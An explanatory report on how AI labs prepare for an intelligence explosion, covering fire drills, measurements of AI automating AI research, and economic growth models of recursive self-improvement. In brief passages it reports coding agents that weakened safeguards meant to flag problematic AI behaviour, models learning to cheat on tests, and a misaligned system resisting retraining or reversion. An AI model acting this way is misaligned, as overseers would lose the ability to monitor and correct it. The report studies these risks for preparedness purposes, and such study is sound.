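# Self-improving AI systems and how labs prepare for an intelligence explosion: fire drills and capability-surge planning

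## What an intelligence explosion is and why developers plan for one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed it. In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a research agenda for The Anthropic Institute, its research arm (Anthropic, 2026). One question on the agenda was how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, with an exercise that "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments".

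If a company's models began to improve much faster than anyone had planned for, someone would have to notice, and the people with the authority to slow the work down would have to know whom to call. A drill lets them practise on an invented case beforehand, while mistakes do little harm. Journalists at Axios, who saw the agenda first, wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that companies do not plan drills for problems they think are decades away. They also called the agenda a positioning play by a firm that has made its name as the responsible one, though the firm could be positioning itself and also expect the problem sooner than that.

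### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do. Developing one begins with ideas, such as a different arrangement of the network, a cleaner mix of data, or a new way of rewarding good answers. Engineers turn these ideas into code. Most are then tested on small models, because trying each one at full size would cost far too much, and those that do well go through larger experiments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, people in the field call some of these experiments "derisking runs" because they prepare for the full-size training run.

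In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts its training material well. Shorter rounds of post-training then teach it particular skills and the behaviour the company wants. A growing share of recent gains comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. Staff test the model for abilities, faults and dangers. Employees often use the new model in their work before customers get it, so it may already have helped to build its successor by then.

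That last point comes from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report divides the staff's work roughly in two. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data.

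The other main input is computing power, or compute, and most of it appears to go to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The shares were about 23% and 12% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. All three companies spent most of the money on trial and error, including experiments, training data generated by other models, and unreleased models, though three companies are a small sample. OpenAI has since committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

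AI systems can take over the work of a lab's staff, but they still need chips to run experiments. A million automated researchers would have to wait for computing time unless they found ways to learn more from each experiment.

### Automation, recursion, explosion and surge

Four terms need keeping apart, because people often use them as if they were one.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the engineering and research that go into new AI systems. Toner and colleagues apply their version of the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a coding assistant to a process with no people in it. Recursive self-improvement is the more specific case in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, which then does the same. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company had not reached this point and that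 reaching it was not inevitable.

A company can automate heavily without recursive self-improvement. A laboratory could have models write all the code and run all the experiments while a few dozen people choose which experiments are worth running and which results to believe. It might work several times faster than before, but without those people the research would soon lose direction.

Recursive improvement need not lead to an explosion. Suppose each model builds a successor that is better by the same margin. If the first successor takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, then in theory any number of generations fits inside two years. If every generation takes twelve months, progress is steady. If the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, progress slows, even though no human designs anything. The outcome depends on how fast models get better at finding improvements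 compared with how fast improvements get harder to find, a relationship economists have modeled mathematically.

A capability surge is a jump in what a developer's models can do that is too fast for its normal planning and review. From inside the company, an intelligence explosion would look like this, at least at the start, but so would a single lucky discovery about training made by a person, with no self-improvement loop involved. Managers would probably not know at first which of the two was happening, which is a reason to rehearse for a surge without assuming its cause.

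### From Good's argument to a plan

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists early in its timeline of such ideas. The British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

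The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge challenged that proviso in 1993. In the essay reprinted as The Decoder's *The coming technological singularity*, he objected that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Even if a machine could design a better one, Good's argument also doesn't establish how much better it would be, or how soon it would arrive. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000.

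Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats self-improvement as an investment in which a mind uses its thinking to improve that thinking, and the outcome depends on the rate of return. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, expected the path to human-level AI to be long, but thought the step from there to superintelligence might be very short. Good's argument assumed a machine that beats everyone at everything, but the current concern requires only systems good enough at AI research to do a growing share of it.

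Sam Bowman's "Checklist" (2024) describes what a company would have to do about an intelligence explosion. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic, but he wrote it as a personal essay and stressed that it did not commit the company to anything. The first of its three chapters, preparation, lasts until AI could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. In the second, systems of about that level do much of the remaining safety research, which Bowman called making the AI "do our homework". The third covers the period when models are broadly superhuman, and it lists no tasks because the company should have made its important decisions by then.

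Two items in the plan bear directly on fire drills. Bowman wanted the company to be ready to pause development or withdraw a model quickly, with the practical steps worked out and the finances and morale to survive the pause. Bowman also warned that the second chapter would probably begin gradually and ambiguously but could end abruptly if automated research reached the speed of an intelligence explosion. The plan drew criticism at once. In a long reply beneath the essay, one reader objected that it left protection against the most determined state-backed thieves until too late, since models that speed up research fivefold would be worth stealing well before they were superhuman. The reader also found no clear account of how the company meant to leave the final stage safely.

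### The hazards

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, and even about whether progress would speed up or level off. They broadly agreed that one is possible and that preparation should start now. The organisers also doubted that new data would settle the dispute in time, since each side could fit the same evidence to its own view of how research works. A company that waits for agreement may therefore start preparing too late.

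One hazard is the volume of output. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, supposed ten thousand AI agents, each producing about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which comes to around a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week would get through about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Much of what an agent produces is scratch work that nobody needs to read, and nobody reads everything a human workforce writes either. But another AI system would have to reduce every ten thousand pages to one, and the reviewers would have to trust its selection. A mild form of this problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where Favaro and Clark reported that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

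Flaws can also pass from a model to its successor. Developers already use models to filter training data, grade answers and help with safety training. At the Georgetown workshop, one company employee described using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. A grader that misses a certain kind of error will reward that error in the model it grades. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is the serious case. Favaro and Clark worried that the rare instances seen today could compound over generations of models, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

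Lermen added that safety work might not keep up because an automated researcher can score a coding method by whether the program runs, but there is no comparable score for honesty. Automation may thus make models more capable faster than it makes them trustworthy, and a strong enough misaligned system might resist the usual remedies of retraining or reverting to an older version. Any step in this argument could turn out to be wrong. Favaro and Clark also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people had missed, or sensibly stop.

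Dangerous abilities may arrive before the defences against them. In a recent example, training models to write better software also made them better at breaking into it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence initiative, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems. Favaro and Clark noted that the difficulty had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough. Defenders had a head start in that case, but a capability surge could bring several such abilities at once, in biology as well as computing, with no time to arrange a head start.

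An intelligence explosion could also widen the gap between rival developers. If one developer is six months ahead when its research accelerates tenfold, it will gain another five years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time the second reaches the same point. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, warned that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict, and that the lead itself could weaken the checks on whoever held it. Denain and Wu's figures give some reason to doubt that leads would last. If most spending goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns what works can avoid much of that spending. But their data on three companies showed no clear evidence of this, and followers would find it harder to learn what works if the leader kept its best models inside the company.

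### The benefits, and the clock

The same speed could do a great deal of good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists possible gains including much longer healthy lives, material abundance and better tools for cooperation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, the text of a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October, expected most of the benefit to come through science, and pointed to AI-designed drugs already in trials and models that operate laboratory equipment. This matters for planning because a long halt after a false alarm would delay treatments for patients.

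Much of the benefit would reach people after the explosion. Favaro and Clark observed that a model cannot learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use, and Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. Slow institutions delay harms as well as benefits, and their slowness is also the central problem in planning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thought does not. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The compression matters because people would still think and talk at their normal speed, as if they had lived through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took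 part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

A company's own decision-making could also fall behind. If progress sped up tenfold, a board that meets every three months would face two and a half years' worth of progress, at the usual pace, between meetings. The gap is wider outside the company. Anthropic's agenda contrasts AI capabilities that advance in months with regulation, insurance and infrastructure that take years to respond. AI advisers may help, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think they could help a lot, but somebody still has to read the advice and decide whether to believe it. A company can reduce delays by settling some questions in advance, such as who may halt a training run overnight and whether the board must be told first.

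## How much of AI research AI systems already do

By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news report on measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The 26% figure does not measure how fast progress is. METR, an independent evaluator, put progress at nearly twice its earlier pace.

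Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings, which would inflate the number if Claude tends to overrate itself. But this bias could explain the growth between February and August only if it had increased greatly over that period. The average also covers work ranging from fixing bugs to deciding what to study, and AI systems have progressed much further on some kinds than on others. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their rivals may have automated more or less.

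### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its coding agent. (An agent is a model that can act as well as answer, for instance by running a program and reading its output.) Company leaders have quoted figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generates some of the remaining lines automatically.

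The share of code lines that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the thinking it did, because an engineer may have specified every detail of a change or only described a symptom. Anthropic also has a separate Claude judge whether each coding session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one such problem, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours and would have taken a person two or three days.

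Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of this code, but many thought it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed.

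OpenAI published its own measurements in September and November 2026. The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a researcher's task with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did worst at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users, with a success rate of 25%.

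OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they learned to delegate only what agents do well, the rate would rise even with no improvement in the models, whereas the figures would understate any improvement if researchers began delegating harder problems of the same length. Researchers can't distinguish these effects using records of everyday work; they need to test the models on the same tasks.

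### Running experiments

A model that does new research should at least be able to reproduce published results. CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests this by giving a model the code and data behind a published paper. AI systems reproduced the results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later, so the test can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

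Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is a small version of how experimental research works. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

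The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code they use every day, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The human figure also covers no more than a working day, and a person with a month would get further. The fair comparison is between models on the same code, where the gain within a year was very large.

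*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gives a better idea of how much such progress helps people at work. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it didn't measure the gain over working without AI.

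Neither test measures how much work agents now do. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. Attendance fell during the year at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

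It is less clear that all this activity produces more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's chip supply had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026), a sceptical forum commenter, pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the charts in the November report show experiments per researcher almost levelling off while agent use rose sharply. Much of the agents' work may be wasted, or the chip supply may already be the limit, in which case further gains have to come from choosing better experiments.

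### Proposing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents chose the experiments themselves. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise the training of a stronger one? The floor for the score was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Anthropic then measured how much of the gap between them a method recovered:

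share recovered = (method's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings with one another. They used about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing.

Two people working a forty-hour week put in about eighty hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. That matters less than it would among people, because a company can buy agent hours far more easily than it can hire researchers. The more serious weakness is that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had hundreds of hours to improve their score on a fixed metric, so they may have found methods suited to that set-up. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and for many safety questions, nobody knows how to write one.

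Anthropic also compared models with people on a smaller decision, the choice of the next step in an investigation. Staff took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model received only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which also had the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

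Anthropic chose these moments because the human's decision had room for improvement, so the results do not show that the models make better decisions than researchers overall. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

These win rates leave the model far from superior to the researcher. If all decisions were of these two kinds, and the model won 64% of those where the researcher went astray and 20% of the other kind, it would win more than half overall only if the researcher went astray in roughly two-thirds of decisions or more.

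The 127 moments were included to check the judge, and they show that it did not simply favour AI suggestions. However, the judge had information about where the person's step had led, while it had to estimate where the model's would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful because both models were tested on the same moments. Researchers who already suspect a dead end would benefit from a second opinion, but people on a detour often don't realise it.

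The most careful comparison with human experts comes from outside the large labs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. It covers only the part that comes after the problem is set. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent writes and runs the code. This second agent is the same in every run, so a model gains nothing from being better at programming.

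Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading labs and universities, and paid them to read up on their subject first. The experts worked through the same coding agent, with no AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research. The best human attempt at each task became the standard, and the main measure was how much computing each side needed:

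compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

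Their final scores after all 40 hours showed no such acceleration. By that measure, models improved at a constant rate, doubling every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. An expert's score barely rises late in an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. A lab that is short of chips would still value getting good answers much sooner.

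The transcripts also showed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment, so some of its apparent progress could have been luck. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts it was competing with had been able to see their scores. But researchers at a frontier lab usually have to invent their own measure of success, so the lower number may better reflect ordinary working conditions.

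Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, some altered a component, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result doesn't show that models can't. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for a new idea to produce better results.

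### Choosing directions

Researchers must first decide which problems are worth working on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answer. Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, which the models could not do, but the gap is still wide. The modest human figure also suggests that good judgement of proposals is hard to define and even harder to train.

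OpenAI's records of what its staff ask agents to do show a similar pattern. The company sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, notably for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. The company measured output in tokens, which undercounts planning because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines.

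In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The Rundown AI reported that when the researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's main models, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the main training run. If so, an AI system has already contributed ideas, as well as labour, to the next model in its own line. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. It is disputed whether progress depends on that edge at all, since most advances in AI come from many small improvements.

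### Supervising training

Agents are good at watching large training runs for crashes and unusual changes in the metrics. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of these monitoring tasks, about three times their rate for inference and serving code. Agents can monitor a run overnight without losing attention, and they can compare its steady stream of numbers with those from earlier runs.

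Failures in the remaining 21% could still be expensive. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a missed fault can spoil days of work on thousands of chips, but both count equally in a success rate. A fault in the model's behaviour may not show up in the figures at all. For example, if the agent fails to notice that a model has learned to cheat on its tests, the run can look healthy.

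Agents with access to a company's systems can also damage its supervision of AI. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reported. An agent that monitors a run therefore needs limits on what it may change, and someone else has to check that those limits hold.

### What people still do

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. In OpenAI's own data for the six months before the announcement, people stepped in to help at least once in more than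 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

People still define most of the problems, decide what would count as an answer when there is no obvious score, and judge whether a surprising result is real or an accident of one run. In tests, models are weakest at these tasks. The tasks are also the hardest to test, so a model could improve at them for some time before anyone had good evidence of it.

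Other decisions stay with people because companies have not handed them over. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and they would keep that authority even if a model were better at making these decisions. But researchers may end up letting models choose the experiments without ever deciding to, by accepting more of the models' suggestions each month.

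## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

If AI systems took over the rest of the research, progress would probably jump at first, because a lab would suddenly have many more researchers. Whether it then kept speeding up would depend on how fast the workforce grew compared with how fast improvements became harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary lab in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought. The lab has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so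 progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in six weeks and progress speeds up. Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software it can take this form:

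growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Its growth rate is its percentage increase over a given period. L is research labour, whether by people or AI systems. The constant c sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team improves the software at half the percentage rate once A has doubled.

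While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Progress is steady when the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives a ratio that economists call the returns to research effort, or r:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

Anyone who knows how fast software improved and how fast the research workforce grew can therefore estimate r before AI does all the research.

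Full automation changes what determines L. If the researchers are themselves software, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the first equation gives:

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

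The step L = kA is safest when software improves only by needing less compute to run. When software becomes more capable instead, the chips may run the same number of better researchers, and GovAI had to assume that this gain was equivalent to a proportional increase in their number. The equation undervalues greater ability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one.

The constant k determines how fast progress is at the start but not whether it accelerates. GovAI estimated that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a day of research work. That would be enough for an automated workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of researchers at frontier companies today. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as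 current ones. Forethought considered a less favourable case, in which the first expert-level systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A after full automation takes four months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1, β equals 1/r, which gives:

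length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 2 this is about 0.71, and for r = 0.7 it is about 1.35. The table shows the first eight doublings, with times in months.

| Doubling | Improvement in A so far | Length if r = 2 | Total time if r = 2 | Total time if r = 1 | Length if r = 0.7 | Total time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
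| 2 | 4× | 2.8 | 6.8 | 8 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 8× | 2.0 | 8.8 | 12 | 7.2 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 16× | 1.4 | 10.2 | 16 | 9.8 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 32× | 1.0 | 11.2 | 20 | 13.1 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 0.7 | 11.9 | 24 | 17.7 | 57.2 |
| 7 | 128× | 0.5 | 12.4 | 28 | 23.8 | 80.9 |
| 8 | 256× | 0.4 | 12.8 | 32 | 32.0 | 112.9 |

A 256-fold improvement takes just over a year if r is 2 and more than nine years if r is 0.7. But the cases are hard to tell apart early on. All three reach the first doubling at the same time, and the fastest and slowest reach the second less than three months apart. A company watching its own progress might not know which case it was in until it had little time left to respond.

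Self-improvement that eventually fades can still be fast at first. Forethought worked through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month instead of four. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to the current yearly improvement from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research. A company with such systems could therefore face a capability surge even with r below 1.

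At r = 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time:

4 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 13.7 months

The equation stops describing anything a lab could do long before the fourteenth month, when it implies that the software would become infinitely efficient. After twenty doublings the software would be a million times as efficient, and its efficiency would double again in under three hours, although a frontier training run can now take three months or more. Some research steps must be done in sequence, and chips run at a finite speed. The value of r would also fall as the software approached the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, where further research would achieve nothing. GovAI added that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table. We can therefore use the example to judge whether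 the first few doublings get shorter or longer, but it is little help in predicting where the doublings end.

### Adding experiments to the model

So far the model treats labour as the only input to research, but automated researchers would also have to share the chips that run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include experiment compute as a second input. The simplest way to combine the two is the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics:

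research effort = L^α · E^(1−α)

Here E is experiment compute and α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is labour's share. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^α, which is about 1.4 if α is 0.5. Research effort then takes the place of L in the growth equation:

growth rate of A = c · (L^α · E^(1−α))^λ · A^(−β)

With E fixed and L = kA, the growth rate depends on A^(αλ−β). It rises only if αλ is larger than β, so the condition for acceleration becomes:

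α · λ/β > 1

This condition is much harder to meet. If r is 2 and α is 0.5, the product is exactly 1, and the fastest case in the table becomes steady growth. If r is 1.4, α has to be above about 0.71 for growth to speed up.

Spending gives some idea of α because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a company trying to get the most research for its money will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If α were also a third, r would have to exceed 3. However, the estimate covers the development of particular models, not all of a lab's research. Some published estimates of r also already allow for fixed compute, so multiplying them by α would count that limit twice.

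Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought argued that if it eventually let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. As long as useful experiments stay the same size, doubling A doubles the number that can run on the same chips. Both inputs then grow with A, and the condition is again λ/β > 1. If experiments must grow with the newest models, this advantage disappears.

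Cobb-Douglas also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other moderately well. If labour can easily replace compute, perhaps because careful researchers need fewer experiments, α drops out of the condition. If it can't, the supply of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, though they could not determine from their data from four companies how easily labour replaces compute.

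### What the estimates of r rest on

Eth and Davidson defined r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. This equals λ/β when λ is 1. Their main evidence came from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

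Its central estimates for other kinds of software varied more: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method used in planning and scheduling), 1.6 for how much data systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Eth and Davidson thought all four were less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition was.

Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general, but advised particular caution about it. The median algorithm for large problems had improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. This figure deserves little weight because most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

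These studies largely miss improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Forethought judged that each of these might double r, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips had been growing throughout the period and would not grow in a software-only explosion. An α of 0.5 would produce the same reduction. The final range, which comes in large part from judgement rather than measurement, includes both the runaway case in the table and a loop that fades faster than the r = 0.7 case.

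The growth in chips may also have inflated the original estimates because each new generation of hardware let researchers work at a scale nobody had tried before, where easy improvements were still available. With a fixed stock of chips, that supply of easy improvements would stop.

Most studies also measure the cost of training a model, but the size of the automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether research lowers both costs equally well. Counting researchers is also crude, because it can miss contributors in neighbouring fields and treats a beginner and a leading expert as equal.

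Later estimates have similar problems. GovAI drew on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the subfields the 90% interval extended below 1. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about seventeen months.

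A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though large teams usually lose some effort to duplication and waiting. Whitfill and Wu rule out values above 1 in their own model. The estimate may be this high because it includes gains that came from additional chips, not researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues counted both compute and people as research inputs. They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. So most of the central estimates for AI are close to the dividing line or somewhat above it, and their uncertainty is larger than their distance from the line. These estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but they can't show that it would happen.

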